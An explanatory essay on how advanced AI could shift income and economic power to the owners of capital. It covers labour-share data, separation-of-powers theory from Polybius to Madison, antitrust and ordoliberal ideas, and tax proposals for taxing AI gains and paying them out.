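# Political Tools for Redistributing Economic Power Generated by Advanced AI

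## How AI could concentrate economic power

Economic power is the ability to decide what is invested, produced and paid, and through those decisions to influence other people and the state. In a market economy, people get it mainly by owning things that production needs or by supplying work that owners cannot do without. Advanced AI could weaken the power that comes from work. If machines do most of the work people are now paid to do, income will move to the owners of chips, data centres, robots and AI companies, and wealth on that scale brings political influence. Economists, lawyers and political theorists disagree about whether democratic states could redistribute that power, which tools would work, and whether those tools would last.

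The full argument applies to transformative AI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically valuable work with the help of robots. No such AI exists yet. Weaker versions apply to AI that replaces people in many jobs but not all.

### Wages, profits and rents

National income is divided into a labour share and a capital share. The labour share goes to workers as wages and benefits. The capital share goes to the owners of capital, which is everything productive besides labour, such as a barber's chair and scissors, a factory's equipment, or a hall full of servers. In rich countries, the capital share has historically ranged from 20 to 40 percent, according to economist Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality in a fully automated economy.

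Capital income consists of normal returns and rents. The normal return is the minimum needed to persuade someone to make an investment, and economists call anything above that rent. Suppose that a data centre costs $100 million and that investors would build it for 8 percent a year. If it earns $20 million a year because its owner has few competitors, $8 million of that is normal return and $12 million is rent. A state can tax part of the $12 million and still leave investors with a reason to build, but a tax that cuts into the $8 million may deter them.

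Governments can redistribute income or wealth through taxes and transfers after people have received it. They can also use predistribution, which changes who owns income-earning assets before the income arises, for instance by giving every child a block of shares at birth.

### Why replacing labour moves income to owners

Machines have been replacing particular kinds of work for centuries, yet wages have grown along with the stock of machines. The usual explanation is that labour and capital complement each other, so more of one makes the other more valuable. In Trammell's example, a third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so as owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and workers earn more. Accumulation by the rich therefore raised wages and lowered the return on capital, which kept accumulation from reinforcing itself. Trammell therefore rejects the historical account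 of Thomas Piketty, the French economist who argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate without limit unless wars or heavy taxes interrupt it. Most of the evidence supports Trammell on this point. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, a result that is very robust at least for the United States.

That correction depends on a shortage of workers. Suppose a machine can do a whole job without an operator. No employer will pay a person much more for that job than the machine costs to run, so the running cost caps the wage. The displaced workers can still move to jobs that machines cannot do. Now suppose that machines become able to do those jobs too, including building more machines. Extra robots are then useful without extra workers, and owners can add millions of them without the earnings of each one collapsing. Output grows, perhaps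 very fast, and nearly all the payment for it goes to the robots' owners. Trammell expects their share of total income to rise towards 100 percent. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reach much the same conclusion with a formal model in which almost all income eventually goes to computing hardware and robots.

Forecasts that AI will concentrate economic power to an extreme degree depend on machines being able to do all the essential tasks. If AI is only a very productive tool, and some important goods still need people, then human work becomes the scarce input and spending shifts towards it. Labour's share of income could then rise, an outcome related to what economists call the Baumol effect. Someone who doubts that robots will ever do the last tenth of the work therefore has good reason to doubt forecasts of extreme concentration.

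Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. Trammell allows that pay could be very high in absolute terms even under full automation, since a small share of an enormous output may still be large. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by a careers-advice non-profit, also takes seriously the possibility that wages will collapse to very low levels and stay there. In both cases, workers receive a much smaller share of total output.

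### Why the income would go to a few

The effect of a shift from wages to capital income on inequality between people depends on who holds the assets, as Milanovic (2017) showed in *Increasing Capital Income Share and Its Effect on Personal Income Inequality*. A rising capital share turns almost directly into greater inequality under what Milanovic calls "new capitalism", but it need not do so in a socialist economy.

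Imagine a village of a hundred people who all earn the same wage, but only one owns all the machines. When wages make up 60 percent of the village's income, the owner receives a little over 40 percent of the total. If wages fall to 10 percent, the owner receives a little over 90 percent. If the villagers owned the machines equally, the same fall would not change anyone's income.

Actual economies are much closer to the village with one owner. Growiec and colleagues point out that labour is naturally spread out because each person has one brain and can't accumulate more. Talent and schooling make wages unequal, but only within limits. Capital has no such limit, so a person can own a thousand times what a neighbour owns, add to it every year and leave it to heirs. Ownership of AI is even more concentrated, because training a leading model costs so much that only a handful of companies can do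 it. A company can also copy a finished model almost instantly onto whatever hardware it has, which helps the leader take most of the market.

Economists usually measure such gaps with the Gini coefficient. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. To calculate it, take the average gap between two people picked at random, divide by the mean, and halve the result. Trammell gives these values for the United States:

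| What the coefficient covers | Gini | Average gap between two random people |
|---|---|---|
| Income before redistribution | 0.42 | 0.84 times the mean |
| Wealth | 0.75 | 1.5 times the mean |
| Shares in listed companies | above 0.9 | more than 1.8 times the mean |

The figure for shares is Trammell's own estimate, which readers can check. In 2023 the wealthiest 1 percent of households held 54 percent of household-owned public stock, the next 9 percent held 39 percent, the next 40 percent held 6 percent, and the bottom half held 1 percent. If holdings were equal within each group, the Gini coefficient would be 0.90. The true value is probably higher, since holdings within the top 1 percent are surely very unequal. The wealth figure is less reliable. Trammell first used 0.83, from a report by the bank UBS, and switched to 0.75 after that report went offline. Growiec and colleagues quote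 the same numbers from Trammell, so their paper does not add a second estimate.

If all income came from capital, and everyone's capital were equally productive, the US income Gini coefficient would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell thinks 0.75 is too low a forecast, because real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and a cheap house isn't used to make chips, robots or energy. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42 percent held no stocks in 2022.

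The gap could then widen over time. Rich people save more of their income and often earn higher returns on it, partly because some of the fastest-growing investments are open only to large private investors. Trammell estimates that private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now. By the time such a company sells shares to the public, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did in November 2026, its founders, early employees and private backers have already received the gains from its early growth. Inheritance would also matter more. Today, a young person without family money can save from wages. If wages became a trivial part of income, what people own would depend almost entirely on what their parents owned and chose to pass on.

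Advanced AI would give its owners independence from workers as well as wealth. Large undertakings have so far needed many people to cooperate. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. 80,000 Hours notes that the leaders of such efforts have to convince those people that the work is good, or at least acceptable. An owner whose workforce consists of AI systems would not need this consent. A government that depends on taxes from a few AI companies would also have less reason to respond to citizens whose work it no longer needs.

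80,000 Hours also gives reasons why power might stay spread out. Cheaper ways to reach the technical frontier could multiply the number of AI companies, laggards could catch up, and competition could make capable models available to everyone. No company yet earns as much as 1 percent of the world's output, so by this measure power is still fairly dispersed.

### Where things stood in late 2026

Workers' share of US income has reached a record low. In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income earned in producing the country's output. That put 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

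Under a second official measure, which covers only businesses outside farming, the labour share was 52.7 percent in the same quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). It had been 66.2 percent at the end of 1960, according to the chart accompanying Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). All such figures depend on conventions, such as how statisticians split a self-employed plumber's income between work and tools, but the recent decline appears under any of them.

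Pay has not fallen in absolute terms. *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (New York Fed, 2026) explains that the labour share drops whenever productivity, prices or both grow faster than wages. The BLS release shows that in the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.4 percent, while hourly compensation rose 0.7 percent after inflation.

Much of the fall in labour's share of income came before AI, so AI cannot explain all of it. In the Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026), Vaishali Garga and Giovanni Olivei describe a sharp drop from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, a stable decade after the Great Recession, and a new decline since the pandemic. The Boston Fed's *Productivity Improvements and Markup Normalization Can Support Further Wage Gains* lists causes that researchers have proposed for the older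 drop: automation, technology built into new equipment, globalisation and the rise of China, weaker bargaining power among workers, and greater pricing power among large firms. Several of these may have worked at once. Garga and Olivei compared industries and found that technological change played some role in the recent decline. They found less evidence that firms had simply gained market power, although new technology may have helped some firms to gain it.

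In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein finds the timing of the fall in labor's share of income odd. Before 2000, low unemployment usually increased workers' bargaining power and raised their share, but this time the share fell while unemployment was low. Something seems to have weakened the link between scarce workers and a larger labor share, but the timing alone does not show what.

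Evidence on jobs is mixed. Michael Barr, a US Federal Reserve governor, saw "relatively little displacement" of workers so far and even some evidence of added jobs, Reuters reported in *Fed's Barr* (2026). He also saw signs that AI was substituting for younger and less experienced workers in some sectors. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on surveys of firms only in New York and northern New Jersey. Barr thought that enough competition among AI companies could make AI a cheap commodity whose gains spread widely, much as happened with the internet, but that otherwise the gains would go to the owners of a few winning companies. The case for expecting extreme concentration thus rests mostly on reasoning about what future AI will be able to do, with only modest support from 2026 statistics.

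### What people receive, own and decide

A policy can change what people receive, what they own, or what they can decide. It can easily change one of these without the others, though debates about AI wealth often treat them as the same. Suppose the machines in the village now produce everything, and the villagers vote for a tax that takes the owner's whole income and shares it equally among all hundred people. The Gini coefficient for income is now zero. But the other ninety-nine still have almost no economic power, because the owner chooses what the machines make, whom they supply first and whether to build more of them, and can threaten to switch them off if the next vote goes against the owner.

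Even equal ownership could leave control concentrated. If every villager held 1 percent of the machines through a fund, and the fund's manager cast all the votes, the manager would still make the decisions. The state could also hold this kind of control. Trammell describes an economy in which the state owns all the capital, while individuals receive cash, choose what to consume and vote, but make no decisions about production. Trammell prefers spreading capital itself, arguing that only this keeps "real power" widely distributed as well as income. Control can also shift while income and ownership stay the same, as when a law requires a railway to carry every customer's goods on the same terms.

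Proposals for dealing with AI wealth, and doubts about them, fall into five groups. Some economists would tax the gains and pay the revenue out to everyone, while leaving the companies in private hands. Others want the public to own part of the assets, through equal individual holdings or a public wealth fund, which the state creates to hold assets for the public. Advocates of stronger competition law would break up the largest firms or bar a company in one line of business from owning a business in another. Critics of public ownership answer that a state with large stakes in AI companies would combine economic and political power, leaving citizens more exposed than before. Pessimists doubt that democracies will manage any of this, because the very wealthy may capture the state, or because citizens whose labour nobody needs may lose the power to demand it.

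## What separation and division of powers mean for private wealth

Separation of powers means assigning the functions of government (making laws, carrying them out and judging disputes) to different institutions. Division of powers is the broader idea of splitting power among bodies, levels of government or social groups so that each can check the others. Lawyers normally apply both to the state. But the writers who developed these doctrines also worried about property, and some modern scholars think the doctrines give reasons to limit the power of companies and their owners.

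### Polybius on mixed government

In *The Histories*, the Greek historian Polybius set out in the second century BC to explain how Rome had come to rule nearly the whole known world in less than fifty-three years. He gave most of the credit to Rome's constitution. He thought that simple constitutions decay. Kingship turns into tyranny, aristocracy into oligarchy and democracy into mob rule, and then the cycle starts again. He thought the usual cause was inheritance, because children who grow up with power and plenty, and with no memory of anything worse, abuse both.

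In Polybius's account, money helps ruin a democracy. Rich men who can't win office on merit spend their fortunes on gifts to the people, who get used to living on other people's property. A bold leader then turns the people to violence, and they plunder and banish others until they have a master again. The gifts he described came from ambitious individuals, who could stop giving whenever they liked. A payment that everyone is legally entitled to is different, but it too would leave people living on what others own.

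Polybius argued that Rome had slowed this decay by mixing all three forms. Two consuls commanded the armies like kings, an aristocratic senate controlled the treasury, and popular assemblies passed laws and decided on war and peace. Each needed the others. A consul in the field had almost unlimited authority, but his legions got no grain, clothing or pay unless the senate agreed. The senate could not meet if a single tribune, an official who answered to the people, objected.

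Some of these checks worked through private wealth. Only the people could pass a law that reduced the senators' fortunes. The senate had the final decision on contracts for public buildings, harbours, mines and farmland, in which, Polybius says, almost everyone had a stake. Senators also judged most of the large civil lawsuits. Citizens were therefore reluctant to oppose the senate, whatever their formal rights. Polybius thus already treated citizens' economic dependence on the senate as a source of its political power.

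The people's check on senators' fortunes proved weaker than Polybius believed. In 133 BC, within his lifetime, the tribune Tiberius Gracchus got the assembly to limit how much public land one man could occupy. The legal power to redistribute land did not protect Gracchus from a group of senators and their followers, who clubbed him to death. The commission kept redistributing land for some years afterward, so the law did have effects.

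### Harrington on the balance of property

In 1656, seven years after England executed its king, James Harrington published *The Commonwealth of Oceana*, a plan for a lasting republic set in an imaginary country much like England. He argued that political power follows the ownership of property. He reasoned that someone who lacks bread will serve whoever provides it, so whoever feeds a whole people rules them. Soldiers need to eat too, so an army eventually obeys the people whose land supports it.

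For Harrington, the form of government therefore depends on who holds the land. If one man owns about three-quarters of it, the country is an absolute monarchy. If a nobility owns that much, it is a mixed monarchy, in which the king can't rule without the nobles. A commonwealth needs land so widely spread that no small group can outweigh everyone else. Force can sustain a government that doesn't match the distribution of land, but not for long. Harrington thought an even split, with nobles and people each owning about half, was worse still, because neither side can win without ruining the other.

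Harrington's remedy was an "agrarian", a permanent law on landholding. Nobody could buy land that took his income from land above £2,000 a year. Anyone who already had more than that would have to divide the land among his sons if he had more than one, though an only son could still inherit everything. With two sons in each generation, an estate worth £10,000 a year would become two of £5,000, then four of £2,500, then eight below the cap. Once every estate had come under the cap, a country whose land yielded £10 million a year would have at least 5,000 landowners. Land would still be held very unequally, which Harrington accepted. He thought that a gentry too small to outweigh the people was "the very life and soul" of popular government. He paired the agrarian with secret ballots and regular rotation of offices to keep both land and power from concentrating in a few hands.

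Harrington had a low opinion of power that rested on taxes. He wrote that a state that pays its army only from taxes is picking plums from trees rooted in other men's ground, and that the owners come to hate it. He was discussing soldiers, not welfare payments, but the image fits the choice between taxing the owners of AI and sharing the ownership. Citizens who receive transfers depend on the state's ability to keep collecting money from people who would rather not pay, while owning part of the asset would give them a claim of their own.

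His theory applies less clearly to assets other than land. Harrington himself thought money was usually too mobile to support a government, being "upon the wing", though he made an exception for trading cities and countries such as Genoa and Holland. He also argued from a few ancient and modern histories and did not test the theory systematically. Modern democracies look like counterexamples. A small minority owns most American shares, yet voters choose governments that tax that minority. A defender of Harrington could answer that most people now live on wages and can change employers if they dislike the terms. On that reading, work has given modern citizens the independence that small farms gave Harrington's, and his theory would become more plausible if AI made their work unnecessary.

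Few Americans at the founding cited Harrington directly, but the National Constitution Center's introduction to Harrington credits him with a profound influence on Montesquieu, Blackstone and Hume, whom Americans of the time cited constantly.

### Montesquieu and Madison

Most people trace the separation of powers to Book XI of *The Spirit of Laws* (1748), by the French judge and philosopher Montesquieu. He observes that anyone with power tends to abuse it and to push it as far as it will go. His remedy is to arrange government so that "power should be a check to power". If the same people make the laws and enforce them, they can write oppressive laws and then apply them oppressively. If judges also make laws, nobody can be sure what a court will do to them. For Montesquieu, liberty is the peace of mind that comes from not having to fear other people.

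*Montesquieu's Day in Court*, a 2026 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that US judges have turned the separation of powers into a strict rule that Montesquieu never proposed. He wrote of a "certain distribution" of the three powers, and the England he admired mixed them freely. The king made law through treaties, and the House of Lords heard appeals. Two scholars quoted in the note say Montesquieu never used the word "separation." He didn't use the noun, but he did insist that judging be "separated from" lawmaking and enforcement. The note's larger point still holds, because Montesquieu cared much more about whether the powers could restrain each other than about keeping them fully apart.

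The note also describes how Montesquieu built on Polybius's balance of social classes, which matters more for private wealth. He sometimes used "three powers" to mean the king, the nobles and the common people instead of the executive, the legislature and the courts. He thought people distinguished by "birth, riches, or honours" should have their own legislative chamber, and that this chamber and the commons should be able to block each other. The courts had almost no part in this balance. He called the judiciary "next to nothing" and imagined temporary panels of laymen.

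The US Constitution gives neither rich nor poor Americans a chamber of their own. In Montesquieu's England, wealth had a formal place in the constitution, which both protected and limited it. Wealthy Americans must instead seek political influence through elections, lobbying, lawsuits and ownership of things that governments need. Separating the three branches doesn't by itself balance rich and poor, because the American founders left out the part of the older theory that was meant to do so. The *Harvard Law Review* note uses this history to criticise how courts read Montesquieu, but it doesn't propose a chamber for billionaires or a modern tribune of the poor.

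James Madison, who did more than anyone to design that constitution, called the unequal distribution of property "the most common and durable source of factions" in *Federalist 10*, a newspaper essay of November 1787. But he opposed equalising it, and the same essay lists an equal division of property among the "improper or wicked" projects that a good constitution should frustrate. Madison wanted a republic so large, and with so many competing interests, that no unjust majority could easily form. He worried much less about a selfish minority, because he thought the majority could outvote it. If that minority owns most of the economy, his argument depends heavily on the majority still being able to do so.

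In *Federalist 47*, Madison read Montesquieu as allowing the branches of government to overlap partially, and as forbidding only that the same hands hold the whole power of two branches. If the same standard applied to wealth, a business owner would threaten the constitution by controlling both a dominant industry and the government that regulated it, but not merely by sitting in a legislature.

In *Federalist 51*, published in February 1788, Madison argued that legal boundaries between the branches were not enough, and that the people in each branch also needed the means and the personal motives to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He added that judges whose pay depended on the legislature would be independent in name only. Madison was thinking of dependence on other branches, but a legislator who needs a few donors to keep a seat has a similar problem.

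### Extending the doctrines to firms

By the 1930s, New Deal lawyers had already extended concerns about the power of kings to corporations. James Landis, who helped build the American regulatory agencies, compared concentrated corporate power with the power of the Stuart kings. He wanted regulatory agencies, a new institution overseen by courts, to balance it. *Montesquieu's Day in Court* takes this reading of Landis from the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule.

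In *Separation of Powers and Antitrust*, the legal scholar Vincent Martenet compares constitutional law with antitrust law, the body of rules against monopolies and agreements that restrict competition. He thinks the two share a foundation because both deal with concentrated power and its abuse, though lawyers usually treat them as separate subjects. Economic and political power also reinforce each other. A dominant firm's economic power can turn into political power, and a concentrated economy may help an authoritarian regime emerge or strengthen its control, though not automatically. Martenet calls the power of some digital companies "politico-economic" because he sees its economic and political sides as so entangled. These companies control part of the infrastructure of democracy, such as the platforms on which people argue about politics.

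Martenet concludes that democracies need a stronger separation between political and economic power, through constitutional law, antitrust or specific regulation. But he argues that constitutional and antitrust law "should not merge", because they usually address different problems. Keeping them separate is sensible. A competition authority can use evidence on prices and market shares to test whether a firm has excluded its rivals. If it also had to decide whether a company had too much political influence, it would need a standard that nobody has yet worked out, and a government could exploit the vagueness to target companies it disliked.

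The American law professor Kevin Frazier claims in *Rediscovering and Realizing the Anti-Power-Concentration Principle* that the US Constitution already contains a general rule against concentrating power, whether public or private. He breaks the rule into three requirements: only the intended holder may exercise a power, the law must set specific limits on that power, and someone must enforce the limits. He applies it to large corporations, government agencies and the few AI labs whose agents may soon be able to interfere with people's autonomy.

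Justice Elena Kagan mockingly named the "anti-power-concentration principle" in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that protected the head of a consumer finance agency from dismissal by the president. She accused the majority of inventing the principle and remarked that readers who had never heard of a law being struck down on that ground were not alone. Frazier answers with examples from American history. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1816 that Americans should "crush in its birth the aristocracy of our monied corporations". New York's legislature made churches obtain charters and later regulated how they managed their property. The Constitutional Convention declined to give the federal government the power to create corporations.

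This shows that the founding generation feared private power and that legislatures limited it, but it is much weaker evidence of a rule that judges could enforce against a company. The 1792 court case that Frazier cites concerned the branches of government. Congress also chartered a national bank in 1791, so whatever the Convention intended about corporations did not last long. Frazier's principle also applies to regulatory agencies, which he thinks have accumulated too much power as well. Landis, by contrast, wanted strong agencies to balance strong companies. A court that followed Frazier could weaken both companies and agencies, or only the agencies, which are easier to reach through constitutional law.

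German ordoliberals reached a similar concern through economics. They formed around the economist Walter Eucken and the lawyer Franz Böhm at the University of Freiburg in the 1930s, after German courts had spent decades enforcing cartels, which are agreements among firms to fix prices and divide markets. Böhm later described competition as the most ingenious instrument in history for taking power away from people. A baker who is one of fifty can't dictate the price of bread, the pay of bakers or the vote of a town councillor, because customers, workers and councillors can all turn to someone else. On this view, a competitive market limits private power roughly as Montesquieu's distribution of powers limits public power, and nobody has to decide how much power each baker should have.

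Eucken's *Principles of Economic Policy*, published posthumously in 1952, argues that the state should fight economic power itself and not only its abuse. The state would set and enforce general rules, such as open markets, freedom of contract and full liability for losses, but would not steer production. Eucken opposed nationalising monopolies because this would give economic power to people who already had political power. Where a monopoly was unavoidable, he wanted an independent office to make it behave as if it had competitors. This last provision may matter most for AI, because if only a few companies can afford to train leading models, the market will never have many competitors, and ordoliberals would have to rely on a regulator instead of competition, the check they prefer.

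*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) divides society into four actors (people, the state, enterprises and AI) and examines how each uses five kinds of power: economic power, control over information, influence over how people interpret it, recognised authority, and physical force. It then lists the ways each actor can check the others. People can restrain enterprises by shopping elsewhere, striking, damaging their reputation or suing them. The state can restrain enterprises through regulation, antitrust, taxes and purchasing. Enterprises push back on the state through lobbying, donations, capture of regulators, and control of infrastructure the state needs, such as cloud computing.

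The proposed "Madisonian architecture" is meant to keep these forces in balance. Some of its parts spread decisions out, for instance by letting communities veto the use of an AI system and by supporting public, private and open-source development. Others are central, such as an oversight body that can compel companies to hand over evidence, and publicly owned AI infrastructure so that neither citizens nor governments depend entirely on private suppliers. The proposal is designed for liberal democracies with market economies and leaves open how it would work elsewhere.

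For private wealth, the paper's list of checks is more useful than its claim that some AI systems now count as actors, because the list shows which checks AI could remove. Two of the people's four checks on enterprises, striking and shopping elsewhere, depend on work or income that AI may take from them. A strike works only if the firm needs the strikers, and shopping elsewhere requires money. Counting AI as a separate actor could hide this. The paper lists ownership as one way enterprises control AI, and as long as that control holds, whatever power the systems have belongs in practice to their owners.

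### Objections to the extension

Constitutions mostly restrain governments. A US citizen can generally invoke constitutional rights against a police department but not against a private employer, and nothing in Montesquieu or Madison gives a court the authority to break up a company. Frazier's explanation is that the founders had little reason to write limits on corporations into the Constitution, because only six distinctly American corporations existed before 1776 and early ones worked almost as arms of the government. That may well explain why the limits are missing, but a legislature would still have to pass a law to address concentrated wealth. The doctrines of separation and division of powers can only offer reasons for passing one.

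A second difficulty is that separation of powers applies to the functions of government. It keeps lawmaking, enforcement and judging apart because combining them is dangerous, and a company that sells software does none of them. One answer is that the older tradition balanced social forces rather than functions. The senators who worried Polybius were powerful partly because they controlled contracts, and nobles in Montesquieu's scheme had their own chamber because they were rich and well-born.

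Some companies make, interpret and enforce their own rules. Andy Hall, a political economist at the Hoover Institution, made this point about the document that Anthropic calls a constitution for its Claude models, in a post excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI and Constitutions, from My Hoover Institution Colleague Andy Hall* (2026). Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document and can rewrite it at any time, and nobody outside the company could stop it from abandoning the document. Hall praised the content but called the arrangement "enlightened absolutism, written down". The comparison with government becomes serious only when people can't realistically avoid the organisation. A golf club also writes, interprets and enforces its own rules, but nobody thinks it needs an independent court, because people can easily avoid the club.

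Defenders of large firms reply that government needs internal checks because citizens can't easily escape it, whereas customers of a bad company can go to a rival. This is a good argument where rivals exist, and it amounts to the ordoliberal argument for making sure that they do. Frazier points out that most Americans have little or no choice of broadband provider. Martenet, however, warns against assuming that a firm dominates its market without studying that market carefully.

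Being able to leave a company protects people only as customers. Someone who cancels a subscription to an AI service still lives under the laws its owner lobbied for and with the owner's decisions about where to build, whom to hire and what to produce. If AI did nearly all the work, people could still switch between companies' products, but they would have no labour to withdraw.

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the American free-market economist Milton Friedman made the objection that is hardest to dismiss, which is that private wealth protects people from the state. He argued that a dissident in a capitalist country has to persuade only a few wealthy people to put up the money, while one in a socialist country needs the government's permission for a job, a printing press and a hall. His examples included Friedrich Engels, the factory owner's son who helped to support Karl Marx. Martenet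 quotes Friedman's conclusion that economic power can be "a check to political power instead of an addition to it", and adds that political power can surely check economic power too.

Friedman's argument counts against concentrating ownership in the state, and it would count against taxing away every large fortune. It gives much weaker support to letting a small group of owners control most of the economy. His dissident needs many possible backers who are independent of each other and of the government, so that one refusal is not final. If five people own nearly everything and all want favours from the president, their wealth adds to political power. Friedman himself said that private wealth checks the state only while economic and political power stay in separate hands. His argument therefore supports spreading private wealth at least as well as it supports protecting the largest fortunes.

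### Three demands, and where they conflict

The doctrines support three different demands on private wealth. Harrington's theory supports spreading property, so that no small group can outweigh the rest. The ordoliberals' theory supports dividing firms, so that none can dictate terms. Martenet and Friedman, who agree on little else, both give reasons to keep economic and political power in different hands. In the village of a hundred people where one person owns all the machines, each demand would change something different:

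| Demand | What the village does | What may stay as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Spread property | Gives every villager 1 percent of the machines | One manager still runs them all |
| Divide firms | Splits the machines among five competing firms | The same person owns all five |
| Keep powers in different hands | Bars the owner from holding office or funding candidates, and bars the council from owning machines | The owner keeps the machines and the income |

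A village could try to do all three at once, but they conflict. The easiest way to spread ownership is to put the machines in a public fund and pay everyone a dividend. But if the council votes the fund's shares, it holds both economic and political power, which is what Friedman and Eucken feared. If the villagers hold their shares directly, the council has less control, but most people who own 1 percent of a company take little interest in how it is run, so the managers gain the power that the owner lost.

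Spreading property also conflicts with dividing firms, because monopoly is profitable for whoever owns it. Suppose a citizens' fund owns a data centre that earns $20 million a year, $12 million of it monopoly rent. Strong competition would lower prices and eliminate the rent, leaving the fund with $8 million. Citizens would pay less for AI but receive less from the fund. If the buyers are mostly foreigners or large companies, citizens may lose overall and would then have good reason to vote against competition. A government that had promised a generous dividend would also have reason to oppose it.

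Dividing firms takes a strong state, which makes the third demand harder to meet. An official who can break up a company can also threaten to do so unless it hires a friend, drops a news story or supports a candidate. The Roman senate had this kind of power over contractors. It could extend their deadlines or release them from impossible jobs, and Polybius noticed that this kept people quiet. General rules and an independent enforcement office reduce the danger, as the ordoliberals argued, but they don't remove it, because someone still has to decide which firms are too large.

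None of these trade-offs has a standard solution, because a remedy for one kind of AI dictatorship can make another worse. In the Volokh Conspiracy excerpt, Hall distinguishes between a company becoming too powerful for any government to resist, a government using AI to make opposition impossible, and an AI system pursuing goals of its own. Putting the leading AI company under state control would reduce the danger from its owners but increase the danger from the government. People who fear companies more will accept a good deal of state power to divide or share them, while those who fear the state more will tolerate large private fortunes.

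Harrington and Friedman disagree more basically about whether a legal barrier between wealth and government can last while ownership stays concentrated. Friedman's position requires that it can. Harrington's theory implies that it can't, because owners who feed the people and the army will eventually remake the government to suit themselves. If Harrington is right, limits on lobbying and campaign money can at best delay this, and a democracy has to spread property early, while most citizens still have the wages and votes to insist on it. If he is wrong, it can safely leave ownership alone for longer, provided that it guards the barrier well.

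## The case for taxing the gains and paying them out

Governments already tax incomes and spending and pay out part of the money, so taxing the gains from AI would need few new institutions. But the companies would stay privately owned, so the approach assumes, as Friedman did, that a democracy can keep governing people who own most of the economy.

Korinek and Lockwood, two economists at the University of Virginia, have worked out the theory in most detail. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) examines which taxes would raise money with the least damage as machines take over production. *The future of tax policy* (2026), a shorter version for general readers, discloses that Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic and that the company had no input.

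### Why taxes on wages stop working

About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour. Payroll taxes bring in 36 percent of the total and individual income taxes 49 percent, and only about a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income. AI companies add little so far. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a Vanderbilt University catalogue of proposals, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit.

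Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, people lose most of their wages, so taxes on wages fail, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems use a growing share of output to build data centres and power plants, which mostly serve to build more of the same, so taxes on human consumption fail too.

The argument about wages starts from a standard formula for output, Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α). K is capital, L is labour, A is productivity and α is the capital share. Workers receive the remaining 1 − α of output, so a wage tax at rate τ raises τ × (1 − α) × Y.

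A higher tax also makes people work less. In the model, the amount of work is proportional to (1 − τ)^ε, where ε measures how strongly people respond to take-home pay. Output falls too, but by less than work does, because the machines keep running. Revenue is therefore proportional to τ × (1 − τ)^(ε(1−α)). It is zero when the tax is zero and again when the tax takes everything, and in between it peaks at

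τ* = 1 / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Multiplying that rate by labour's share gives the most a wage tax can raise as a share of output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Suppose that ε is 0.5, so that a 1 percent rise in take-home pay makes people work half a percent more. The formula then gives:

| Capital share | Wage tax that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 77 percent | 46 percent |
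| 0.9 | 95 percent | 9.5 percent |

All US taxes now raise about 25 percent of output. With a capital share of 0.9, even a 95 percent tax on wages would raise only 9.5 percent of output, less than half as much. Doubling ε to 1 would lower this maximum only slightly, to 9.1 percent, because wages are just a tenth of output and a tax on them can't raise more than that. As the capital share approaches one, the maximum revenue from taxing wages approaches zero.

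The formula gives revenue as a share of output, so revenue can grow even while that share falls. If AI made the economy ten times as large, 9.5 percent of it would be nearly four times what US governments collect today. But a state relying on wage taxes would collect a shrinking share of the new wealth and could distribute very little of it.

### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood would move most of the tax burden to consumption through something like a value-added tax (VAT), which most rich countries apart from the United States already have. They show that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a wage tax plus a one-time tax on existing wealth.

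Suppose a person has $100,000 in savings, will earn another $400,000 in wages, and will spend all $500,000. Under a 25 percent consumption tax, that money buys goods worth $400,000 before tax. A 20 percent tax on the savings and wages, with no consumption tax, leaves the same $400,000 to spend. In general, a consumption tax at rate t is equivalent to a tax of t / (1 + t) on wages and initial wealth.

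The equivalence matters because the tax does not reduce the reward for saving. At 5 percent interest, $100 grows to $432 in thirty years. A constant consumption tax raises prices by the same proportion now and in thirty years, so a saver who waits can still buy 4.32 times as much. A 30 percent tax on each year's interest would cut the final sum by 35 percent, to $281, but would cost someone who saved for only a year 1.4 percent. Taxing the normal return therefore takes a larger share of savings the longer they are invested.

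In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a government could replace any tax on the normal return with a higher consumption tax and leave nobody worse off. The proof needs strong assumptions, including that everyone can borrow freely and that people's relative productivity never changes. Some prominent tax economists, such as Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, do recommend taxing capital income.

Once wages have disappeared, a consumption tax falls only on wealth. Suppose the council in the village where one person owns all the machines taxes spending and shares the revenue equally among all hundred people. A 100 percent tax would reduce the owner's share of the village's consumption to about 50 percent. A 900 percent tax would reduce it to about 11 percent and leave each of the other villagers with 0.9 percent, which is close to an equal share. Higher rates would bring consumption as close to equal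 as the council wanted.

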